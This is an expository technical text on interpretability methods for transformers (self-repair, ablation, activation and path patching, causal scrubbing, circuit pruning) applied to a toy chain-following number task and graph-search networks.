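Some networks compensate when they lose a part, which researchers call self-repair. Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported an early case in 2022, in the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences about John and Mary. When they disabled the attention heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads, which they named backup heads, took over the copying. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that on more varied text some of these backups also copy names when no heads are disabled, so "backup" describes their role in one task and not a fixed type of head.

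Wang, Variengien and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so could teach it to cope with losses. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late feed-forward steps, which normally lower the favoured token's score, lowered it less. When the replaced output came from a middle layer, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

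The compensation was also predictable. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the layer's original contribution explained 92% of the variance in the later compensation. McGrath and colleagues warn that removing the important parts of a network may have the least effect, which is the opposite of what this kind of test relies on.

Rushing and Nanda looked at smaller parts and more ordinary text. They removed single attention heads from several models, usually over a million tokens of text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the logit of the right token (its score before softmax) with how far that logit fell when the head was removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

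Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Self-repair happens partly because later neurons often cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Normalisation explains another part. Suppose that the network divides the final vector by S normally and by S′ after the cut. If the head directly contributed c to a logit that was originally z, and its replacement contributes nothing, the logit changes by

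(S/S′ − 1) z − (S/S′) c

With z = 15, c = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's contribution, as a rough average over many layers.

Right-or-wrong scoring has an advantage here because the final normalisation can't change which token ranks first. The normalisation can distort a measurement in logits unless the researcher keeps the original divisor.

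*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* suggests that layers respond to one another even in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five of them, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between their contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite vectors and 0 means unrelated ones. This pattern was absent early in training and developed gradually.

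When Patrawala and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer stopped opposing that contribution and, especially in the early layers, even began to write in its direction. They caution that this may be a separate form of self-repair, because so large a change puts the network in a state it never normally enters.

A cutting test correctly leaves a line unmarked if the next layer was going to erase what the line carried. But if the next layer replaces what the line carried after the cut, the test misses a line that the intact network was using.

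None of these studies used the number task, and self-repair may be weaker there. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that networks do not seem to repair the loss of induction heads or of heads that attend to the previous token. Those heads do almost the same work as the pairing and matching steps in the number task. A three-block network with one head per block also has few parts that could take over. Hidden backups are more likely for lines in the early blocks, because a cut in block 0 leaves two more rounds of attention that can respond, while a cut in block 2 leaves only that block's feed-forward step.

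### Scoring by margin

The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. Cutting a line makes the answer wrong when it lowers the margin below zero. A cut that lowers the margin by 4.8 logits, from 5 to 0.2, leaves the answer right, so the line goes unmarked, while one that lowers it by only 0.4, from 0.3 to −0.1, makes the answer wrong, so the line is marked as critical.

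If only two tokens have a real chance, the margins translate into these probabilities for the right answer:

| Margin before | Cost of the cut | Probability before | Probability after | Line marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 99.3% | 55.0% | No |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 57.4% | 47.5% | Yes |

The test leaves a fall of 44 percentage points unmarked but marks a fall of 10. Mueller argues more broadly that any cut-off for importance turns continuous effects back into a yes-or-no graph. Reporting the size of each cut's effect, along with the original margin, avoids this and needs no extra runs.

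Narrow margins can also cause irrelevant lines to be marked by chance. Suppose that cutting an irrelevant line changes the margin by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. A three-block network with 25 tokens has 900 attention lines. With a margin of 5, practically none of them would be marked by chance. With a margin of 0.3 there would be about one, and with a margin of 0.1 about 143. Tian and colleagues do not report their margins, so it is unclear whether this explains their scattered graph.

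A researcher can get a baseline by cutting random lines that, according to the theory, carry nothing useful. Preferably, these lines enter the same position in the same block as the predicted line and have similar attention weights. If cutting the predicted line causes a drop of 3 logits and cutting the comparison lines rarely causes a drop of more than 0.2, disruption alone is unlikely to explain the damage. If the comparison cuts cause nearly as large a drop, the result gives the prediction little support, even if only cutting the predicted line flips the answer.

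One input is also too few to show how often a line is critical. If a line is critical on the only input tested, it could be critical on as few as 5% of similar inputs, at 95% confidence. If it is critical on 30 inputs out of 30, that lower limit rises to about 90%. The facts change position between inputs, so lines have to be counted by what they connect, such as "from the fourth fact to the third", rather than by position number.

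### Starting only from correct answers

The test looks only at inputs that the network answers correctly, which makes useless lines look harmful. Suppose that a network has narrowed an answer down to five tokens and picks among them more or less at random, so it is right 20% of the time. Suppose also that cutting a certain line merely reshuffles the five scores. For 1,000 inputs, the expected result is:

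| | Right after the cut | Wrong after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the cut | 40 | 160 |
| Wrong before the cut | 160 | 640 |

Accuracy is 20% both before and after the cut, because the cut makes 160 correct answers wrong and 160 wrong answers right. A researcher who tests only the 200 answers that were correct before the cut misses the 160 corrected ones, and marks the line as critical in 80% of cases.

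This bias could be severe for unfavourable orders, where Tian and colleagues' network answered correctly about 20% of the time. It should be much smaller for favourable orders, where few of the correct answers can have been guesses.

Testing only the inputs the network answers correctly also hides lines that do harm. An attention line may bring in misleading content that makes the network choose the wrong token, and cutting that line would correct the answer. To fix both problems, researchers can make the same cut on all inputs, including those the network gets wrong, and count the answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

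### Cutting lines together

The direct way to find an OR pair is to cut both lines at once. The 975 lines of a three-block network with 25 tokens form

975 × 974 / 2 = 474,825 pairs

There are also about 154 million sets of three. Testing every possible set is out of the question, since there are 2⁹⁷⁵ of them.

Cutting every pair is practical in a network this small. Tian and colleagues trained theirs for 2,000 passes of 5,400 batches each. Cutting every pair for one input takes 475 batches of the same size, less than a tenth of one training pass. For 1,000 inputs, it takes as many batches as 88 passes, or 4.4% of the training, and each batch takes less computation because the weights don't have to change. Cutting every pair is much harder in larger models. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so 25 tokens give it 43,200 attention lines and about 933 million pairs.

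A damaging pair is not necessarily redundant, since two unrelated losses can add up. The useful quantity is the cost of the joint cut minus the costs of the two separate cuts:

| Cost of first cut | Cost of second cut | Cost of both | Difference | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 4.3 | The lines back each other up |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0 | Their effects add up |
| 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | −4.8 | The network needs both |

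In a similar experiment on GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues sorted the model's connections into AND, OR and additive groups, then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two connections from an AND group did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one from an OR group did little damage. Removing two from an additive group did much more damage than removing one. They had sorted the connections by their response to other interventions, so these results are partly a check that the sorting is consistent. But the OR groups also made sense functionally, because they nearly always joined heads that did the same job, while AND groups usually joined heads that did different jobs.

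### Keeping only the marked lines

A cheaper check reverses the experiment. The researcher cuts every unmarked line at once, keeps the critical ones and sees whether the answer survives.

Under the simpler propagation rules, the nine-token example passes because its 13 critical lines bring 42 to the last position without the other 122. It fails under the fuller rules because the 11 critical lines leave out both OR pairs. As long as cuts only remove information, passing means that the marked lines are enough and that every working set must include all of them.

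A failure in a real network is harder to interpret. It may reveal hidden backups, but cutting more than 900 lines at once also multiplies any damage from the masking method. Restoring lines in groups can help separate these two causes. If one missing line is responsible, halving the restored group each time finds it in about ten runs. If the answer returns only gradually as more lines are restored, general disruption or many small contributions are more likely.

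### Greedy pruning

Greedy pruning searches directly for a small set of connections that still works. The best-known version is ACDC, an automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. It works backwards from the output and tries removing each connection in turn. If a removal increases the output distribution's distance from the original by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC makes it permanent. Otherwise, it restores the connection.

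Because earlier removals are permanent, this search always keeps one line of an OR pair. It removes the first line it tests without harm, and the second then becomes essential. Which line it keeps therefore depends on the order of the search. In the nine-token example under the fuller rules, the search would always return 13 lines, but the order would determine which of the four possible sets it returned. A reader who saw only one set might conclude that position 9 relies on its residual connection, when the attention line from position 1 would work just as well.

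The threshold can also let small losses accumulate, because ACDC compares each removal with the network as already pruned. With a threshold of 0.01, removing 900 connections could in the worst case move the output by almost 9, even though each removal moved it by less than 0.01.

Greedy pruning would do even worse if it judged each cut only by whether the answer stayed right. Starting from a margin of 5, the search could discard an important line whose removal lowers the margin by 4.8, because the answer would still be right. Removing a trivial line would then lower the margin by another 0.4 and flip the answer, so the search would keep that line.

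### Complete circuits, whole paths and sparse networks

Chen and colleagues distinguish two goals that a single search can mix together. The smallest circuit that works by itself needs every AND line but only one line from each OR group, while the smallest circuit whose removal disables the network needs every OR line but only one from each AND group.

They therefore combined a search that corrupts a normal run with one that repairs a corrupted run. To test whether this made the results more stable, they extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair differed. For circuits of 5,000 connections in the John and Mary task, pairs of ordinary ACDC circuits differed on 127 more connections than pairs of combined ones. For EdgePruning, a method that learns which connections to keep, the gap was about 510. Removing the combined circuits also damaged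 the model more than removing the ordinary ones. The two kinds performed about as well on their own, so combining the searches helped find backups but didn't help reproduce the answer.

Removing a whole circuit is a weak test of completeness in the number task. Chain-following needs nearly all its lines, so a graph that contained just one critical line would pass. Chen and colleagues also describe a stricter test, introduced by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, which makes the same further cut in the circuit and the full network and checks whether they respond alike. If a 13-line graph kept position 9's residual connection but left out its backup, cutting that connection would ruin the answer in the graph but not in the full network.

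In *Skill Path*, the same four researchers (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed whole paths instead of single connections. They split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 parts and looked for paths, or chains of parts, that served a particular skill, such as repeating a pattern from earlier in the text. Removing a skill's paths stopped the model from producing its original token on almost all of the 500 samples tested for that skill, while removing 50 or 500 random paths had much less effect. The random baseline makes the result far more convincing, although 500 is only a rough match for the 325 to 622 paths they removed, depending on the skill.

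Their method needs the parts of a layer to add up, but a feed-forward step does not just add its inputs. They therefore include a compensation term for whatever the separate parts don't account for, and they leave this term out of the paths. This is awkward for AND arrangements. In Chen and colleagues' toy transformer, an AND step outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1. Two inputs of 1 produce 1 together but 0 separately, so the entire result would go into the compensation term and be missing from the paths.

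Another option is to train networks that are easier to cut. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit chose the right closing quotation mark in Python code. It still worked after they removed the rest of the model, and removing it made the model fail. But sparse models were less capable than ordinary models of the same size, and they became hard to interpret as they grew.

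Sparse weights would not remove every backup from the number task. A network uses the same weights at every position, so even a very sparse network can have attention lines between all positions. The start token 31 would still occur at positions 1 and 9, and the network could learn to take it from either one.

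## What activation patching adds

A cut can show that the answer depends on a line, but not what the line carries. Suppose the network stops answering 42 when the line from position 6 to position 8 is cut. The line may have carried 42 or something else the network needed, or the cut may just have disrupted the next block. Activation patching can distinguish between these cases. The researcher replaces what the line carries with what it carried on a different input, after working out which new answer the network should give.

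### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". It has four steps:

1. Choose a clean input and a counterfactual input that resembles it but has a different answer, here Paris and Rome.
2. Run the network on both inputs and store its internal values, or activations.
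3. Run it again on one of the inputs, but replace one activation with the stored value from the other. The network then recomputes everything that depends on it.
4. Compare the output with those of the two ordinary runs.

The usual measure is the logit difference, LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). It should be positive on the clean input and negative on the counterfactual one.

The replacement can go in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "noising" for putting counterfactual values into the clean run, and "denoising" for putting clean values into the counterfactual run. Noising in this sense need not involve any random noise. For denoising, Zhang and Nanda scale the effect as

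recovery = (LD_patched − LD_counterfactual) / (LD_clean − LD_counterfactual)

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. For noising, one minus this value gives the share of the preference that the patch removed.

The choice of counterfactual prompt determines what activation patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt locates the parts that deal with the language.

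### Patching a single route

An ordinary patch replaces a component's whole output, so every later component that reads it gets the new value. Path patching changes only what one chosen receiver gets from one chosen sender.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study of the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about John and Mary, does this with two extra runs on the original input. In the first, the researchers swap the sender's output and record what the receiver would now compute, holding the other attention heads at their original values to block every indirect route through them. In the second, they replace only the receiver's value with the recorded one and measure the logit difference.

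Path patching can distinguish two cases that look the same under ordinary patching. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B amplifies the effect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the method into a formal way to state and test such claims.

In the number task, an attention line is already a single route that adds one term, A_ij x_j W_vo, to the receiving position. This term is the line's message, so a researcher can swap the message and leave the rest of the sum unchanged.

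### Changing one fact

Take the four-step example and change its last fact from (74, 42) to (74, 88):

| Input | Sequence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31 59 59 67 74 42 67 74 31 | 42 |
| Counterfactual | 31 59 59 67 74 88 67 74 31 | 88 |

After block 0, position 6 holds 74 and 42 in the clean run and 74 and 88 in the counterfactual run. Activation patching reruns the clean input and, in block 1, replaces only the message from position 6 to position 8 with the one from the counterfactual run.

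Under the propagation rules, position 8 still receives 59 and 67 from position 4, but it now receives 74 and 88 from position 6. In block 2, position 9 matches position 8 through their shared token, 59, and receives 88. The network should therefore answer 88, a number that does not occur in its own input. Position 6 still holds 42, but 42 never reaches the last position.

If the researcher cuts the same line instead, the rules predict only that 42 is lost, not what the network will answer. Almost any kind of damage could make the answer wrong, but an answer of 88 is much harder to get by accident. A network that picked at random from all 81 tokens would give 88 about once in 81 attempts, and one that picked a token from the clean input would never give it.

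The logit difference between 42 and 88 shows the same contrast. Suppose it is 6 on the clean input and −6 on the counterfactual. A cut that removes 42 without replacing it would bring the difference to about 0, because the network then has no information favouring either number. A successful patch would bring it close to −6.

The difference between 74 and 88 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so (74, 88) could have occurred in training, whereas the other three facts could not. Replacing 88 with 87 would make all four test facts. There are 29 tokens not already in the input that could replace 42 in this way. If the answer followed the patched token in nearly all 29 cases, the result would be very unlikely to be luck.

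The researcher must also choose between replacing the whole message and replacing only its content while keeping the clean attention weight. The choice should make little difference here, because position 8 uses token 74 to find position 6, and that token is the same in both inputs. A large difference would mean that the attention depends on the second token of the fact, contrary to the rules.

This pair of inputs tests only the route that 42 takes. Of the 13 lines that the simpler rules predict to be critical, only three carry anything different in the two runs:

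- the residual connection at position 6 in block 0
- the attention line from position 6 to position 8 in block 1
- the attention line from position 8 to position 9 in block 2

Patching any of the other ten should change nothing, even though the network needs them.

### Changing the intermediate token

A second counterfactual tests how the model connects the two halves of the chain. It replaces both occurrences of 59 with 64, which gives 31 64 64 67 74 42 67 74 31. All the facts are still test facts, and the answer is still 42.

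Two messages in block 1 carry 59 to where it is needed. One runs from position 2 to position 9, and the other from position 4 to position 8. The rules predict the following when a researcher patches them into the clean run:

| Patched message | Position 8 after block 1 | Position 9 after block 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59, 67, 74, 42 | 31, 59 | 42 |
| 2 → 9 | 59, 67, 74, 42 | 31, 64 | Wrong |
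| 4 → 8 | 64, 67, 74, 42 | 31, 59 | Wrong |
| Both | 64, 67, 74, 42 | 31, 64 | 42 |

Either patch alone leaves positions 8 and 9 with no token in common, so 42 cannot pass between them. With both patches, they share a token again, 64. Applying both should therefore restore the answer that either one alone ruins.

Cuts cannot produce this pattern, because cutting both lines leaves positions 8 and 9 with nothing in common, just as cutting either one does. General disruption is also unlikely to explain the pattern, since a second disturbance would normally make things worse.

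### What other kinds of network should do

Networks that reach 42 in other ways should respond differently. The next table compares a chain-following network with three alternatives: one that stores the answer for 31 in its weights, one that looks up the whole input, and one that picks the token that never comes first in a fact. All the cuts and patches are in block 1.

| Intervention | Follows the chain | Stored answer for 31 | Looks up the whole input | Picks the token that never stands first |
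|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 6 → 8 | Wrong | 42 | 42 or wrong | 42 |
| Put 88 into 6 → 8 | 88 | 42 | 42 or wrong | 42 |
| Put 88 into 6 → 9 | 42 | 42 | 42 or wrong | 88 |
| Put 64 into 2 → 9 | Wrong | 42 | 42 or wrong | 42 or 64 |
| Put 64 into 4 → 8 | Wrong | 42 | 42 or wrong | 42 |
| Put 64 into both | 42 | 42 | 42 or wrong | 42 or 64 |
| Change 42 to 88 in the input | 88 | 42 | 42 or wrong | 88 |

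The lookup column applies when the altered inputs were not in the training data. If they were, the network might also have stored 88 as an answer. A network that only guesses should show no stable pattern, because its guess does not depend on the patched token.

Researchers can distinguish chain-following from the surface cue only by patching one route at a time. With this method, 88 should take effect through position 8 in one network and through the direct line to position 9 in the other. Changing the input does not distinguish them, because both networks answer 88. Patching everything that position 6 holds after block 0 does not either, because it changes what position 6 sends to both position 8 and position 9.

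A network is harder to classify if it has memorised some answers on top of a working procedure, as Du and colleagues' networks had. A patch could disrupt the memory so that the procedure produces the output instead. The network would then answer 88, although its original answer of 42 had come from memory. This is a concern mainly for training inputs.

All these results are predictions. Tian and colleagues report only masking, in the revised version of their paper too.

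### Why the direction matters

Noising and denoising can give opposite results on the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a component C that depends on A and B. If C needs both (an AND arrangement), giving either one a counterfactual value breaks the answer. But restoring only one in the counterfactual run achieves nothing, because the other is still wrong. If either one is enough (an OR arrangement), the reverse holds:

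| Arrangement | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Answer breaks, so both show up | Answer stays wrong, so neither shows up |
| OR | Answer survives, so neither shows up | Answer returns, so both show up |

Noising therefore misses the same arrangements as cutting one line at a time, and denoising can detect them. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) draws the same contrast and adds that noising also detects arrangements whose contributions are additive.

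When contributions add up, noising can give a clearer signal than cutting. Suppose two lines both carry 42, and each adds 3 to the logit of the token it carries, so the logit difference between 42 and 88 is 6. Cutting one line lowers the difference to 3. Patching 88 into one line lowers it to 0, because the patch takes 3 from the logit of 42 and adds 3 to the logit of 88.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. They illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize".

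Noising shows that the circuit needs the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron. The neuron's stored value already reflects the clean words and the clean head, so restoring it brings back the result of everything before it. Restoring a late component can therefore recover the answer even when earlier components did most of the computation.

The number task gives a similar contrast if the counterfactual input contains entirely different numbers. Noising any of the eight predicted attention lines should break the answer. But restoring just the message from position 8 to position 9 in block 2 would bring 42 back to the last position, because that message contains the result of the earlier merging. When only 42 changes to 88, noising and restoring should agree at each of the three lines on 42's route.

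### Causal scrubbing

Patching one message tests one claim. Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis, by making every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the method. The researcher writes down a simple diagram of the supposed computation and states which part of the network corresponds to each step. The method then allows two kinds of replacement:

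- The researcher can replace an important value with its value on any other input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent.
- The researcher can replace an unimportant value with its value on any input at all.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a component only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Its output on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its output on (8, 0, 4). The algorithm starts at the network's output and works backwards, choosing a random permitted replacement at each step.

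In the four-step example, one hypothesis might be that the message from position 6 to position 8 represents only the fact (74, 42). Scrubbing could then replace that message with the corresponding one from any other input that has the same fact in the same place. It would also fill the lines that supposedly do not matter with messages from random inputs, which tests those lines together without leaving them empty.

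The score compares losses, where a loss measures how bad the network's predictions are:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_shuffled is the loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, applied the method to a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The intact model had a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling raised it to 4.30. They first hypothesised that two attention heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and that a third checks the nesting. The scrubbed loss was 0.52, which recovered 88% of the gap between those two losses. Adding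 the condition that the string starts with an opening parenthesis lowered the loss to 0.30 and raised the score to 93%. When the hypothesis specified in more detail how the heads get their information, the loss was 1.22 and the score only 72%.

These percentages look better than they are, because shuffling is a very weak baseline. About 26% of the strings were balanced. A classifier that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, which counts as 87% recovered. The detailed hypothesis recovered less than that, although its accuracy of 82% was higher than the 74% that comes from always answering "unbalanced". The scrubbed network was right fairly often but made some very confident mistakes. Chan and colleagues say that the percentage is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses and is not very meaningful as a fraction.

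A hypothesis can score highly and still contain errors. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* warns that the method may fail to reject a hypothesis that is too unspecific. A discussion there also points out that effects can cancel. If the replacements raise the loss by 1 on half the inputs and lower it by 1 on the other half, the average doesn't change and the hypothesis appears perfect. Comparing losses input by input would reveal this.

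### How much depends on the counterfactual and the metric

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of counterfactual and metric affects the result. They used only denoising patches, so their figures may not apply to noising.

One study compared two ways of corrupting the input. The first replaces a key word or name with a similar one, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". The second adds random noise to the word's embedding. In GPT-2 XL, the noise method produced a peak around layer 16, suggesting that the feed-forward steps there were especially important for recalling facts. The peak was not prominent with swapped words. It was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping, depending on how many neighbouring layers were patched together. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping gave more concentrated effects than noise.

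Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network in a state that doesn't occur in training. In the circuit for John and Mary, the heads that copy the right name normally gave it 58% of their attention. After the researchers added noise to the repeated name, these heads split their attention 26% to 21% between the two names. Restoring the heads that guide them only partly repaired the model's preference for the right name, but fully repaired it after a swap. Swapping is easy in the number task because each item is a single token and any number can replace another.

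The choice of which word to change can matter just as much. Patching missed most of the three heads that copy the right name when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", but nearly all their methods found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead. The same limitation explains why changing 42 to 88 reveals only three of the 13 predicted lines.

The metric can hide effects too. In one test, the corrupted model gave the right name a probability of 0.03, so a patch could lower that probability by at most 0.03, however harmful the component was. Measuring probability therefore missed one of two heads known to hurt the model's performance, while measuring the logit difference found both. Heimersheim and Nanda add that probability distorts effect sizes, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on its starting value.

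They generally prefer the logit difference, but it has a weakness in denoising. In the counterfactual run, the wrong answer has a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that merely damages the network can shrink that gap and look like a partial recovery. If the logit difference is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the counterfactual run, damage that brought it to 0 would count as 50% recovery. Checking the logits for 42 and 88 separately would help to show whether the right answer's logit had risen.

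### Misleading subspaces and rival explanations

Researchers sometimes patch only part of an activation, such as one direction in a vector, because they think that direction encodes a particular feature. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a patch can have the expected effect even if the network does not normally use that direction to pass the feature on.

For example, a tiny network takes a number x, stores three values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always x and comes from the third value, because the second is always zero and the first isn't used.

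Suppose the clean input is 1 and the counterfactual is 5, so the stored values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching only the direction that mixes the first two values equally replaces (0.5, 0.5, 0) with (2.5, 2.5, 0), so the stored values become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had found where the network keeps x, but the patch actually used a value that has no effect on the output to activate a normally inactive route.

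In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it would also cover some intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attributed the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The toy example still shows that a successful subspace patch does not by itself reveal which route the model normally uses. Replacing the whole message from position 6 to position 8 avoids this particular problem because it does not pick out a direction, but replacing only the part that seems to encode 42 would not avoid it.

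Another difficulty is that several explanations can pass the same tests. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network.

The changed-fact test is also consistent with more than one explanation. Position 8 might send the whole run 59, 67, 74, 88 to the last position, or only a summary that 59 eventually leads to 88. Both explanations use the same lines and predict the same answers to all the patches above. The tests could therefore show where the network joins the facts without showing how it represents the result.

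### When cutting is still the better tool

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. One reason, from Redwood Research, is that researchers usually want to know whether the information in a component matters, not how the network would behave without the component. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also reports an argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes a model too far from activations that could actually occur.

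But sometimes we want to know whether the network needs a component at all. Deletion is the better test for anything that stays constant across inputs, such as the position information in the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues studied.

Cutting also suits a first survey. It requires no counterfactual input, and if the masking method is sound, a single pass over the lines can mark all 13 lines in the prediction. Patching compares two inputs and can find only the lines that carry something different between them, so a patching survey needs several well-chosen pairs. Suitable pairs may be hard to construct in ordinary language, because the two prompts should have the same number of tokens and differ in only one relevant way.

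Patching in a value from another input does not always do less unintended damage than using a constant, as Li and Janson's comparison with the best constant showed. The patched value can introduce wrong information. This is useful when the researcher has predicted its effect, but it makes the patch a poor measure of how much the network loses without the component.

Recent comparisons suggest using more than one method. They include Chen and colleagues' search, which combines noising and denoising, and the tests with average values in *Circuit Condensation*. Both studies covered whole circuits in language models, so they do not show how often cutting and patching a single attention line would give different results.

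A researcher could easily combine the two tools in the number task. For a nine-token input, they could cut each of the 135 lines to find candidates, then patch each of the three lines on 42's route with the activations recorded for each of the 29 replacement tokens. This would take 135 runs for the cuts, 87 for the patches and 30 to record the activations.

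## Reconstructing whole computations in small networks

Cutting or patching a single line tests one step of a supposed procedure. Several groups have used such interventions on small networks trained on related tasks to work out the whole procedure from input to answer. Some of these networks follow a chain on one input and take a shortcut on another.

The task closest to the number task is graph search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, each input lists the edges of a directed graph in random order, followed by a start vertex and a goal. The network has to output the next vertex on a path to the goal. An edge plays the same role as a fact in the number task, but several edges can leave one vertex, so the network has to work out which of them eventually leads to the goal. The lookahead is the number of steps it must search to do this.

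The networks had six blocks with one attention head each and read up to 128 tokens, enough for 41 vertices. They had no causal mask, so the order of the edges could not block a transfer as it can in the number task. The researchers kept token and position codes in separate parts of each vector instead of adding them, which made the networks easier to analyse.

### Lines that matter because they are weak

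The analysis begins in the last block. The researchers set each attention weight into the last position to zero, one at a time, and recompute the logit of the network's original answer. If this logit falls by more than 0.4, they mark that attention line as important, even if the answer stays the same.

They then do the opposite, raising each weight to the largest value in its row, rescaling the row so that it adds up to one, and marking the line if the logit falls by more than 0.4. They added this second test because in some blocks a position attended strongly to every other position except the one that mattered.

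A simple case shows how a weak line can carry information. Suppose that five positions hold the tokens a, b, c, d and e, and that the last position gives a weight of 0.25 to each of the first four and almost none to the fifth. It receives

0.25 (a + b + c + d)

A low attention weight on e identifies that token if a later step can detect which one is missing. Cutting the line from e changes almost nothing, because its weight was already close to zero. Raising that weight to 0.25 and rescaling gives all five tokens a weight of 0.2, so the weights no longer distinguish e from the others.

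Tian and colleagues only removed lines, so their test would miss a line like this. Nobody knows whether their networks have any such lines, but they could be tested for by raising the weight of each attention line between different positions, one at a time. That would take only 900 more runs per input, one for each line.

In earlier blocks, the researchers make the same two changes to each weight. They mark a line if changing it lowers the answer's logit by more than 0.4 or noticeably alters the weight of a line already marked in the last block. The second criterion finds lines whose content determines where a later block attends.

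### From marked lines to an explained answer

The researchers next test why each marked line is active. They replace one vertex number throughout the input with a number that does not occur there, or erase the code for one position. They keep the earlier attention patterns fixed and check whether the score between the line's two ends changes. Doing this separately for the query and the key shows what information each end must contain. For example, if a line joins the path 1 → 2 to the path 2 → 3 because both contain vertex 2, replacing 2 at either end should change the score.

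The researchers then rebuild the computation from the first block upwards. At the start, each position holds only its own token and position code. A line counts as explainable if both ends already hold everything its score depends on. The receiver then holds the features from both ends. This is similar to the propagation rules for the number task, but the transfers come from the trained network instead of being assumed. Finally, the researchers discard every line with no explainable route to the output.

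The researchers compare the graph that remains for one input with path-merging, a procedure in which each vertex's position stores the vertices reachable from it and every block joins overlapping stretches of path. They count an input as explained only if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, an unbroken sequence of merges carries that vertex to the last position. With this criterion, readers don't have to judge by eye whether the graph resembles path-merging.

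They applied this test to 2,000 unseen inputs, 100 for each lookahead. Path-merging explained almost all of these inputs in the trained networks, but the analysis did not find it in an untrained network.

That control was necessary because, if no line in the last block passes the threshold, the researchers mark the lines with the largest effect, so they have something to explain even in a network where no line matters much. The untrained network shows that the later steps do not turn arbitrary lines into path merges. But it is an easy control because its attention has no learned structure, and it does not test whether a network that relied on surface cues would also pass.

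The training graphs strongly affected what a network learned:

| Training graphs | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|
| Random graphs, mostly with a lookahead of 1 or 2 | Low at larger lookaheads, even at 5 |
| Stars, with chains leading out from the start | Reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on random ones |
| Balanced graphs, with all lookaheads up to 20 equally common | Nearly perfect on all three kinds |
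| Balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 | Good up to 14, but not beyond |

The balanced graphs include extra branches and vertices that make simple cues useless. For instance, a start vertex with no incoming edges would be easy to recognise without any search.

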